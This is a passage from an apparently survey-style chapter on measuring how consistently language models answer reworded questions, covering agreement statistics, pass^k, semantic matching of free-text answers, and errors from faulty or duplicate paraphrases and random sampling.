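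On the social norms problems, PC is higher where clues are unlikely. This reflects higher accuracy rather than greater stability, because wording also accounts for a slightly larger share of the variation there. Wording accounts for more of the variation when clues are unlikely in all three groups, though the difference is large only for everyday scenes. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that clues cannot fully explain the model's inconsistency, because it occurs with or without them.

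The share due to wording also helps interpret their training results. They compared versions of RoBERTa trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). More text raised both accuracy and PC throughout this range, but the share due to wording fell quickly up to 100 million tokens and then hardly changed. After that point, PC rose about as much as expected from the gain in accuracy.

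When responses are labeled only as correct or incorrect, chance-corrected agreement can be perfect even for a model that gives the same answer to every problem. A model that always answers "weakens" gets every paraphrase of some problems right and every paraphrase of the others wrong. None of the variation in its correctness comes from wording, so its PC and its kappa on correctness are both 1, whereas kappa on the answers themselves would be undefined. Srikanth and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on 5% or less of the task's training examples behaved this way. They were about 50% accurate and highly consistent, and their PC fell as further training taught them to distinguish between problems. Anyone who has only correct/incorrect records should therefore check accuracy before treating a high kappa as a good sign.

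### Requiring every answer to be right

The all-correct rate has several names in the literature. For *ParaRel*, Elazar and colleagues report it as a joint score of consistency and accuracy, counting a fact only if the model fills in the blank correctly in every pattern. Their constant baseline is perfectly consistent, so its joint score equals its accuracy. A model's joint score cannot exceed its accuracy, which was 48.1% for BERT-large. A high score is harder to reach for kinds of fact that have more patterns.

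The rule also works when the items in a set have different right answers. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) proposed making small edits that change a test item's right answer. Contrast consistency is the share of the resulting sets in which the model gets every item right. In the bowling example, an edit might send the ball into the pins instead of the gutter. A model that always answers "weakens" would get every paraphrase of the gutter sentence right but fail the contrast set. Setwise agreement would be useless for such sets, because a perfect model has to give different answers. An all-correct rate on paraphrases rewards a model for ignoring irrelevant changes, so it doesn't test whether the model notices relevant ones, as contrast consistency does.

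Like setwise agreement, an all-correct rate depends heavily on the size of the set. Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, dealt with this by scoring smaller groups as well. Their consensus score, CS(k), is the share of groups of k wordings in which the model gets all k right. If it gets c of a set's n wordings right, there are C(c, k) such groups out of C(n, k), so

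CS(k) = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Averaged over sets, CS(1) is accuracy and CS(n) is the all-correct rate. The formula for CS(k) is the previous section's g-wise formula without the groups in which every answer is wrong. Adding those groups back for k = 2 gives pairwise agreement on correctness, which PC estimates.

Shah and colleagues applied the score to questions about images. They took 40,504 questions, each about a different image, and had people write three rephrasings of each. The writers saw the question and its answer. A second group rejected 1,320 rephrasings that were ungrammatical or had changed the meaning, and these were rewritten. An answer counted as correct if it earned any credit under the dataset's usual scoring, which is a lenient standard. Even so, Pythia, a version of which had won the 2018 competition in this task, answered all four wordings correctly for only 39.5% of the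 questions.

They also tried to improve the models by training them to write a question that fits their own answer and then give the same answer to that question. For a model called BUTD, this raised CS(4) from 34.5% to 42.6%, but raised accuracy on the rephrased questions only from 51.2% to 52.6%. Most of the gain in CS(4) apparently came from concentrating correct answers in the same sets of rephrased questions, which accuracy does not measure.

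At least one of the published CS(k) scores must be wrong or come from a different calculation. With sets of four, each increase in k should lower the average CS(k) by no more than the previous increase did, because a set with three right answers loses the same amount at each step, and sets with one or two lose most at the first step. For the model MUTAN, Shah and colleagues report 56.7%, 43.6%, 38.9% and 32.8% for k = 1 to 4. The last drop is 6.1 points, but the one before it is 4.7.

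### The same formula for repeated runs

The measure pass^k, from the previous section, applies this formula to repeated attempts at a task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, language models that can look up and change records in a shop's or airline's database. Another language model plays the customer. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer all the necessary information. The table matches the terms of pass^k to those of CS(k).

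| | CS(k) | pass^k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n | wordings of a question | attempts at a task |
| c | wordings answered correctly | successful attempts |
| Estimate | C(c, k)/C(n, k) | C(c, k)/C(n, k) |

The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which Yao and colleagues estimate as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Developers use it for tasks like programming, where a test can identify a successful attempt. A customer can't identify one that way, so *τ-bench* uses the stricter measure. Pass@k corresponds to the any-correct rate, and the stricter measure corresponds to the all-correct rate. The difference between them is the share of groups of k attempts that contain both successes and failures.

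On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every attempt at every task had had a 61.2% chance of success, all eight attempts at a task would have succeeded only 2% of the time. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

The contrast between wordings and runs is less sharp in *τ-bench* than the table suggests. Yao and colleagues turned random sampling off for the agent but left it on for the simulated customer, who could therefore word the same request differently each time. They describe pass^k as capturing how well the agent handles conversations that differ on the surface but have the same meaning, which is close to consistency under rewording. But the customer's choices could also change the course of the conversation, and Yao and colleagues traced four of the 40 failed GPT-4o attempts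 they examined to errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions rather than to the agent.

Pass^k is still in use. *T1-Bench* (2026) applies the formula to conversations in which an agent must make every required tool call and get every output exactly right. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by pass^1. This ratio is the chance that two more attempts succeed, given that one has. Its drawback is that it depends on accuracy. For agents that are equally likely to succeed on every task, the ratio is 0.81 at 90% accuracy and 0.25 at 50%. Kappa would be 0 for both agents, because all of the variation is between attempts and none is between tasks.

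### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a test in November 2026 that requires a model to succeed on both repeated attempts and varied questions. The test, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), has 544 elementary prompts, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants.

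*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the main score, family pass^4, gives credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right, with four attempts at each of the four prompts. The 4 in the name is the number of attempts per prompt. A CS(4) score on a family would need only four right answers, one for each prompt.

Each model answered every prompt six times, but Faisal does not explain how the six attempts are reduced to four. The formula from *τ-bench*, on which the benchmark builds, can handle this. A prompt with c right answers out of six would score C(c, 4)/15, and the product of the four prompts' scores would estimate the chance that all 16 answers are right. One wrong answer among a family's 24 would then lower the family's score from 1 to 1/3.

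Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got between 96% and 98% of single attempts right, but their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Requiring 16 right answers magnifies small differences in error rates, so family pass^4 can distinguish models with almost identical accuracy.

The top five models also scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient counterpart of the strict main score. The credit they lost, 14.2% on average, therefore came from families in which they got some answers right and others wrong. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

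The errors were spread very unevenly across families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, got 97.8% of single attempts right. If each answer independently had a 2.2% chance of being wrong, the model would have got all 16 right in about 70% of families. It actually did so in 92.4%, so its mistakes must have clustered in a small number of families.

A model can fail a family because it always fails one variant or because it occasionally fails any of the four, and family pass^4 does not distinguish between these cases. Kelly and colleagues also calculate pass^4 for single prompts, which helps to tell them apart. Single-prompt pass^4 equals accuracy if the model always fails a few variants, but is lower than accuracy if its failures are occasional. The family score is lower than accuracy in both cases.

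Low family scores are only indirect evidence of sensitivity to wording, because a family is not an equivalence set. Faisal says the variants can change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, while the underlying logic stays the same. Two prompts in a family can therefore have different right answers, as in a contrast set, and one picture may be harder to read than another. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 79 of the 136 families include images and that errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%.

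The failure rates also don't apply to everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The prompts had to be easy for people, and at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly. But the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the top five models, so it isn't clear that people would do better if they also had to get 16 answers right.

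## What counts as the same answer in free text

The measures in the previous sections all count matching labels. Reducing an answer to a label is easy when the answer is an option letter or a number, but harder when it is a sentence or a paragraph. Two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing a word. *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite". A character-by-character comparison treats these as different answers.

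Exact matching understates consistency because it misses many answers that mean the same thing in different words. It rarely makes the opposite error, since two identical replies to the same question nearly always mean the same thing. Setwise agreement is affected most, because one unusual phrasing is enough to reduce a set's score to 0.

### How much instability comes from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) investigated how much of language models' reported sensitivity to prompts is due to rigid scoring. They ran seven models from 2024 and 2025 on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the results in two ways.

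The rigid method varied by benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, it took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, regardless of what the model would have written. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it counted the words that the reply shared with a reference answer, so "Fifty years" got only half marks when the reference was "50 years". The other method gave a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the reference answer and the reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the reference.

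For Gemma-2 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point. Model rankings also became more stable on most benchmarks. The table gives the average correlation between rankings under different templates, where 1 means identical rankings. The last column comes from a separate check by human annotators.

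| Benchmark | Ranking correlation, rigid scoring | Ranking correlation, judge | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

On MATH, the rule-based method used algebra software to check whether two expressions were equivalent, and it was as stable as the judge. So the problem is crude matching, which a good rule can avoid. The judge also reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2 for Llama-2-7B, an older model, so the improvement is not due to newer models.

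Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score the replies, and less from the models. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy but weaker for individual questions. For the human check, they sampled 50 questions per benchmark and collected one model's answers under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall. They call this rate high, but for the other 27%, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template.

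The accuracy figures hide these changes because gains and losses cancel out. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely moved between templates, yet 7 of its 50 sampled questions had both right and wrong answers. (A few such cases may be due to the annotators, who had instructions to mark ambiguous answers as wrong.)

The study is also narrower than its title suggests. The templates change the instructions, the layout of the options and, on MATH, the worked examples, but never the question itself. The judge compares each reply with the right answer, so two different wrong answers count as the same result. Faghih and colleagues, who reworded the questions and compared labels instead of raw text, still found many sets with conflicting labels. Rigid matching can therefore explain much of the variation in older benchmark scores, but not all inconsistency under rewording.

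### Comparing answers with each other

A reference answer is no help if nobody knows the right answer, or if it matters whether two wrong answers are the same. The answers then have to be compared with each other. The 2022 paper by Raj and colleagues does this by replacing exact equality in the all-pairs formula with a similarity function f:

Cons(Y) = Σ f(y_i, y_j) / (n(n − 1)).

Here Y is the set of answers y_1 to y_n to the n wordings, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of answers to different wordings. If f is 1 for identical labels and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the pairwise agreement A from earlier sections. f can also be a number between 0 and 1, and there are several ways to calculate it.

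One way to judge whether two free-text answers are the same is to measure the similarity of their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. But closely related answers can still conflict. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, asked Llama 2 7B Chat whether the victim in a US domestic violence case can drop the charges. The model answered no to one wording and yes to another. Both answers are about victims, charges and prosecutors, so their embeddings are likely to be similar.

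BERTScore, a popular measure of this type, gave every model in the 2022 paper an average score between 85.6 and 92.3, while scores from an entailment classifier ranged from 4.4 to 42.5. BERTScore is of little use for comparing these models because it scores them all nearly the same.

A paraphrase detector is a classifier trained on pairs of sentences with the same or different meanings. Raj and colleagues trained theirs on a collection that includes pairs with nearly the same words but different meanings. They counted two answers as equivalent if the detector gave at least a 0.8 probability that the answers had the same meaning.

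Entailment offers a more explicit definition. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, count two answers as the same if each entails the other. They attach the question to both answers because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and so entails nothing. They checked their entailment classifier by hand on 300 generated answers, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

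Requiring entailment in both directions can be too strict. "It opened on 17 November 1869" entails "It opened in 1869", but not the other way round, although most people would accept these as the same answer to the Suez question. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) therefore uses the higher of the two entailment scores. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives an example where two accurate descriptions of heating ice fail the two-way test because they present the information in a different order. It proposes returning to average embedding similarity, which would again give high scores to related answers that conflict.

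The remaining option is to use a language model to judge whether two answers are the same. Its main advantage is that the prompt can specify which differences to ignore. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), for example, instructs the model to disregard hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" matches the same statement without "I guess". This instruction would be bad for testing medical advice, where a hedge may affect whether someone goes to hospital.

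The choice of f affects both the scores and how the models rank. In a 2025 paper, Raj and colleagues tested models on five wordings of each question in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that often elicit common misconceptions. The table shows some of the average scores, in percent.

| Model | Entailment | Paraphrase detector | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 48.2 | 66.4 | 48.1 |
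| GPT-3.5-turbo | 41.5 | 65.2 | 49.9 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 30.4 | 47.7 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 27.5 | 44.0 | 36.6 |

GPT-4 is ahead of GPT-3.5-turbo on the first two measures but behind it on word overlap, and the two Llama models also swap places.

The consistency score depends even more on whether a match requires the same meaning or only the absence of a contradiction. In the 2022 paper, GPT-3 scored 42.5% on entailment and 11.3% on contradiction, so roughly 46% of the comparisons were neither. The model's pairwise consistency is almost 89% if these count as matches and 42.5% if they don't.

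Entailment is an especially strict test for long answers, because two good explanations of the same thing rarely make exactly the same claims. On ELI5, a collection of questions that call for long explanations, Llama 3 8B scored only 8.4% on entailment. This low score may be due more to the strict test than to inconsistency in the model. Comparing the main conclusions of long answers, or comparing their claims one by one, would be more informative.

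### Meaning clusters and human judgement

The 2023 paper by Raj and colleagues generalises the formula further. Each answer gets a score for its similarity to all the other answers, and the consistency of the set is the average of these scores. Averaging f over pairs is one way of calculating them. The other is to sort the answers into clusters with the same meaning and take the entropy of the clusters:

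H = −Σ (|C_k| / n) log₂(|C_k| / n),

where |C_k| is the number of answers in cluster k. This is the entropy from the section on setwise agreement, with clusters in place of labels. For a set of five that splits 4-1, it is 0.72.

Kuhn and colleagues had introduced a similar measure, called semantic entropy, to estimate how uncertain a model is when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. They weight each cluster by the total probability the model gives to the answers in it. In their example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.94 if these count as three answers and 0.33 if the first two form one cluster.

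Entropy comparisons can be misleading unless they correct for the number of answers. Raj and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, on four paraphrases of each question and on the same question at different temperatures. The paraphrase detector matched 53.9% of answer pairs in the paraphrase test and 82.1% in the temperature test, so the model was much more consistent when the wording stayed the same. But entropy was slightly higher in the temperature test, at 1.6 against 1.4, which would suggest that the model was less consistent there. This is probably because the temperature test had more answers per question. Some models had an entropy above 3 in that test, which requires more than eight answers.

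To find out which measure is closest to human judgement, Raj and colleagues had three volunteers label pairs of answers to 100 questions as consistent or inconsistent, once for each of the first two papers. The volunteers largely agreed (Fleiss's kappa was 0.84 and 0.90). The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with their labels.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy of meaning clusters | not tested | 0.83 |
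| Entailment | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | not reported |
| Paraphrase detector | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Shared words (ROUGE-1) | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Shared names | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Entailment did clearly better than shared words both times. Low entropy means high consistency, so the correlation for entropy should be negative, but the paper reports a positive one. It also reports positive correlations of entropy with both entailment and contradiction, so it probably left out the minus signs.

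Even if 0.83 is the right magnitude, it does not show that clusters are better than pairs. Raj and colleagues formed the clusters by having a language model shorten the answers and then judge which were equivalent, whereas the pairwise scores came from smaller classifiers. The higher correlation could be due to the better judge. A fair comparison would use the same judgements for both measures.

In a much larger study, *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,976 people rate the similarity of answers on a six-point scale. The answers came from three open models, each given the same prompt ten times. On questions about short stories, four automatic measures correlated with the ratings at 0.53 to 0.91, depending on the measure and the model. On prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, the correlations were only 0.51 to 0.70. Wu and colleagues recommend involving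 people more often in such evaluations.

Overall, shared words did about as well as embeddings in this study, with correlations of 0.73 for ROUGE and 0.71 for BERTScore. Shared words did poorly in the earlier studies in the table, but those studies used a different task. Wu and colleagues asked how similar two answers were, and answers with many words in common usually are similar. The volunteers in the earlier studies had to decide whether two answers were equivalent, and a single "not" can change an answer's meaning even when all the other words match.

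Recent work still uses all of these methods. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) compares multiple-choice and mathematics answers by rule, and mentions a language model as an option for other kinds. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (November 2026), an overview, covers both entailment classifiers and language-model judges, and describes the judges as more flexible. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses embeddings instead of entailment to form its clusters.

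*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic clusters of answers with clusters made by people, and an entailment classifier did roughly as well as a language model, so the more flexible method is not necessarily more accurate. Most of these papers repeat one prompt instead of rewording it, but comparing the answers works the same way.

### When A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C

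Discrete labels are transitive, which is why a set is unanimous exactly when all its pairs match. Judgements about free text need not be transitive. Suppose three wordings of the Suez question get these answers:

- A: It opened on 17 November 1869.
- B: It opened in 1869.
- C: It opened in March 1869.

Suppose also that two answers match if either one entails the other, as in the more lenient rule above. A and C each entail B, so both match it, but A and C contradict each other. Two of the three pairs match, so pairwise agreement is 0.67. With discrete labels, three answers that are not unanimous can score at most 0.33.

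Whether the set counts as unanimous depends on the rule:

| Rule | Is the set unanimous? |
| --- | --- |
| All pairs match | No, because A and C do not |
| All answers match the original's | Yes if the original wording got B, no if it got A or C |
| All answers are in one cluster | Yes if a chain of matches is enough to form a cluster |

Under the last two rules, the set can score 1 setwise and 0.67 pairwise. Pairwise agreement can therefore be lower than setwise agreement, which cannot happen with discrete labels.

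The cluster rule's result can also depend on the order of the answers. Because Kuhn and colleagues assume that sameness is transitive, they save time by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. *Propaganda AI* (2025) does the same with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. If the procedure starts with B, A and C both join it, and the entropy is 0. If it starts with A, B joins A, but C does not match A and forms its own cluster. The entropy is now 0.92, although the answers and the judgements are the same.

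Requiring entailment in both directions would remove the problem in theory, because mutual entailment is transitive. In practice the judge makes mistakes, and these affect the rules very differently. Suppose the judge gets each pair wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other pairs. The table shows how often it would find a set of five answers unanimous, and the average pairwise agreement. In the second row, the answer to the original wording is one of the four that agree.

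| True split | All pairs match | All match the original | Linked by a chain | Pairwise agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-0 | 60% | 81% | over 99% | 0.95 |
| 4-1 | under 1% | 4% | 19% | 0.59 |

Pairwise agreement stays close to its true values of 1 for unanimous sets and 0.6 for 4-1 sets. The all-pairs rule wrongly rejects 40% of the unanimous sets, since one mistake among a set's ten comparisons is enough to reject it. Accepting a chain avoids this but misses the odd answer in almost a fifth of the 4-1 sets. So if a single deviation could be harmful, the all-pairs rule is safest, but someone should check the sets it rejects before concluding that the model is inconsistent.

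Another solution is to cluster the answers first and use the clusters as labels. *Evaluating Consistencies in LLM responses through a Semantic Clustering of Question Answering* (2024) does this before applying the pairwise formula, with f equal to 1 for two answers in the same cluster. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* has a language model read all the answers at once and give each a cluster number. Every answer then belongs to exactly one cluster, so the three rules agree and the earlier formulas hold again. But the clustering method still has to put B with either A or C, and the final score does not show that this choice was arbitrary.

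### Agreement and logical consistency

Agreement means that the answers to one question are the same. Logical consistency means that statements, which may answer different questions, could all be true together. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) measured how far models' responses about a statement and its opposite failed to add up. For every model, this discrepancy was larger than the change in responses under paraphrasing.

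A set of statements can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is consistent. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give the example of three statements about a train: it arrives at either 8 or 9 AM, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. They proposed the task of deciding whether a set of statements is consistent, and built two datasets for it.

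Set-LConVQA contains questions and answers about objects in images, such as the colour of a desk. Each of its inconsistent sets includes two answers that conflict. Set-SNLI contains sentences that Song and colleagues combined using rules of logic, and some of its inconsistent sets have no conflicting pair. Sets in both datasets average about 3.5 statements, and the tests also include larger sets made by merging up to four of them.

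One method checked every pair and called the set inconsistent if any pair conflicted, while the other gave the checker the whole set at once. The checkers included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and a small "energy" model that Song and colleagues trained to give lower scores to more consistent sets. The results are macro-F1 scores, which average performance on consistent and inconsistent sets. A perfect score is 1, and calling every set inconsistent would score 0.416.

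| Checker | Set-LConVQA, pairs | Set-LConVQA, whole set | Set-SNLI, pairs | Set-SNLI, whole set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.566 | 0.926 | 0.493 | 0.710 |
| o3-mini | 0.908 | 0.974 | 0.655 | 0.919 |
| Energy model, trained on both datasets | 0.440 | 0.969 | 0.534 | 0.941 |

Checking the whole set worked better than checking pairs every time, but only partly because some conflicts don't appear in any single pair. Every inconsistent set in Set-LConVQA contains a conflicting pair, so a checker that made no mistakes on pairs would find all of these sets. GPT-4o's low pairwise score there must therefore come largely from mistakes on pairs, and Song and colleagues note that the pairwise method tends to label sets inconsistent.

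False alarms add up across pairs. Four merged sets contain about 14 statements, which make about 90 pairs. If the checker wrongly reported a conflict in 1% of pairs, it would reject a consistent set of this size 60% of the time. In a further test with the trained models, Song and colleagues found that the pairwise method worked best when they ignored conflicts in up to roughly 20 to 40% of the pairs. On Set-SNLI, the gap for o3-mini is 0.26 instead of 0.07, though some of that increase probably comes from conflicts that can't be found in any single pair.

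These results do not show that setwise agreement detects more than pairwise agreement when a model answers reworded questions with discrete labels. If the labels in an equivalence set are not all the same, at least two differ, so comparing every pair always reveals the disagreement. A computer can also compare option letters without mistakes, so checking many pairs produces no false alarms. Both methods in the experiment judge the whole set and differ only in how much the checker reads at a time. Neither calculates pairwise agreement, which is the share of matching pairs.

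If two free-text answers count as matching whenever they do not contradict each other, a set of answers can get a perfect score on both measures even though the answers cannot all be true. For example, a model might answer three wordings of the Suez question with "either 1859 or 1869", "not 1859" and "not 1869". No two of these answers contradict each other, but the three together do. If a match requires the same meaning, no two of them match and the set scores 0 on both measures.

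## Errors in the measurement: faulty paraphrases, random sampling and small samples

A perfectly stable model can get a low consistency score if some of the paraphrases are faulty. Suppose each set contains an original and nine paraphrases, and each paraphrase has a 3% chance of changing the meaning and getting an answer that no other wording in the set gets. The answers in a set all match only if none of the nine paraphrases is faulty, so expected setwise agreement is 0.97⁹, or about 0.76.

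Pairwise agreement falls much less. Nine of the 45 pairs contain the original, and each of these matches with probability 0.97 because only one of its two wordings can be faulty. Each of the other 36 pairs matches with probability 0.97², or 0.94, so the average over all pairs is 0.95. The table shows the scores of a perfectly stable model at several fault rates.

| Faulty paraphrases | Setwise | Pairwise | Original-anchored |
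| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 3% | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Faulty paraphrases lower setwise agreement less if they are concentrated in a few questions. Suppose a tenth of the questions are hard to paraphrase and 30% of their paraphrases are faulty, while the other questions have no faults. The overall fault rate is still 3% and pairwise agreement is still 0.95, but setwise agreement is 0.90. Some faults also don't lower agreement, because a paraphrase that loses a nuance may still get the same answer.

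A fault rate of 3% is realistic even after careful filtering. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had people check 1,072 pairs of questions. The human verdicts matched the automatic filters' verdicts on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. If every mismatch was a faulty paraphrase that the filters had let through, 2 to 3% of the pairs were faulty.

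Human checks of this size leave a lot of uncertainty about setwise agreement. The 96.9% comes from 460 pairs, so the true mismatch rate could plausibly be between 1.5% and 4.7%. With ten wordings, a perfectly stable model would have a setwise agreement of 0.87 at the lower rate and 0.65 at the higher one. Its pairwise agreement would vary less, from 0.97 to 0.92.

People also make mistakes when they compare questions. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a check in which at least three graduate students judged each of 500 pairs and the majority decided, which guards against one person's mistakes. Clear instructions help too. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gave its validators a list of changes to reject, including flipped negations, changed numbers or names, reversed comparisons, and swapped subjects and objects. The validators then corrected faulty paraphrases instead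 of discarding them. Correcting them is laborious, but it keeps all the sets the same size and retains the questions that are hard to paraphrase.

Lunardi and colleagues used 264,761 machine-written paraphrases and left manual checks for future work. As evidence that the paraphrases were sound, they note that the models averaged 54% accuracy on both the first and the last paraphrase of each question, but the two averages would also match if those paraphrases were equally faulty. Most models were less accurate on the paraphrases than on the original questions, which could mean either that they are sensitive to wording or that some paraphrases no longer fit the answer key.

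In *Say It Another Way* (2025), human annotators assessed 4,452 machine-written paraphrases and found that quality varied among the five candidates for each input. A check of paraphrase quality should therefore sample from all the candidates, not just the first.

The results can help to identify faulty paraphrases. If several models that are otherwise stable all switch to the same new answer on one paraphrase, it probably differs in meaning from the original question. Someone should read the paraphrase before removing it, because automatically deleting every wording that changes models' answers would also delete the evidence of real inconsistency.

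### Paraphrases that are too similar

The opposite error is to include paraphrases that barely differ, which makes a model look more consistent than it is. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) used original-anchored agreement as one of several signs of whether a model reasons without showing its steps. They had a small Qwen3 model write two paraphrases of each of 200 questions, with random sampling to make them vary. They audited the results and found that the two paraphrases were identical for 138 questions (69%), and for 96% of simple arithmetic questions such as "What is 8×6?"

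For those 138 questions, the test effectively had only one paraphrase instead of two. On eight of the 50 GSM8K problems, the paraphrases were apparently also identical to the original, so agreement was certain to be 1. The reasoning version of the model averaged 0.79 on the other 42 problems, and including the eight copies raises its average to 0.82.

Duplicate wordings raise setwise agreement more than pairwise agreement. The earlier model, which gives its usual answer to 95% of wordings, has an expected setwise agreement of 0.60 and a pairwise agreement of 0.905 on ten different wordings. If the ten are instead five wordings that each appear twice, and identical wordings always get the same answer, setwise agreement rises to 0.77. Pairwise agreement rises only to 0.916, because only five of the 45 pairs are duplicates.

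Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies have a similar effect. In *ParaRel*, Elazar and colleagues found higher agreement between patterns that differed only in details such as tense and word order. A strict check for equivalence can make this worse, because the paraphrases most certain to keep the meaning change the wording least. It therefore helps to report how much the wording changed. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses paraphrases as a baseline for judging the effect of other edits to a prompt. It has a language model change a set fraction of the words, because larger changes are expected to produce more varied output.

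The audit by Singh and colleagues also found faults of the first kind. Six of the 100 GSM8K paraphrases stopped mid-sentence. Others included part of the solution, such as one that replaced "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3". This makes the problem easier, but an annotator might well accept the paraphrase because the right answer is the same.

### Separating wording from chance

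A test that runs each wording only once cannot distinguish the randomness of sampling from the effect of rewording. Suppose model A gives its usual answer 90% of the time and one other answer 10% of the time, whatever the wording. Model B always gives the usual answer to 90% of wordings and always gives the other answer to the remaining 10%. With ten wordings chosen at random and one run of each, both models have an expected pairwise agreement of 0.82 and an expected setwise agreement of 0.35, even though rewording causes all of model B's inconsistency and none of model A's.

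The remedy is to run each wording several times. Disagreement between runs of the same wording arises by chance, so it serves as the baseline for disagreement between different wordings. Model A's disagreement is 0.18 both within and between wordings, while model B's is 0 within wordings and 0.18 between them.

For randomly chosen wordings of a question, the difference has a simple form. Let t_l be the chance that one run of a given wording gets label l. Then

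disagreement between wordings − disagreement within wordings = Σ Var(t_l),

where Var is the variance across wordings and the sum runs over the labels. The difference is 0 only if rewording leaves the chance of every label unchanged.

In their later study, Faghih and colleagues compared disagreement between wordings with disagreement between repeated runs of the same wording. They gave four models 402 questions from three benchmarks, each in seven wordings, and ran every wording five times with random sampling. Correctness differed more often between wordings than between repeated runs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, which left little room for any difference. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, answers differed in correctness 17.2% of the time between wordings and 6.6% of the time between runs of the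 same wording, so random sampling accounts for a little over a third of the disagreement between wordings.

A setwise score needs a setwise baseline with the same number of answers, because a larger set is more likely to include an answer that differs by chance. In the same experiment, the probability that five answers were all correct was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points lower when they came from five wordings than when they came from five runs of one wording.

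Repeating a single prompt doesn't show how consistent a model is when the prompt is reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to choose 20 genes from a table of experimental results. For some models, two prompts with similar meanings produced lists with little overlap, even though each prompt gave nearly the same list every time.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the variance of scores among questions, prompts, repeated runs and the interactions between them. It requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same task, answer format and level of reasoning. The ten prompts in *SCORE* would not meet this requirement, because only some ask for step-by-step reasoning.

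### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

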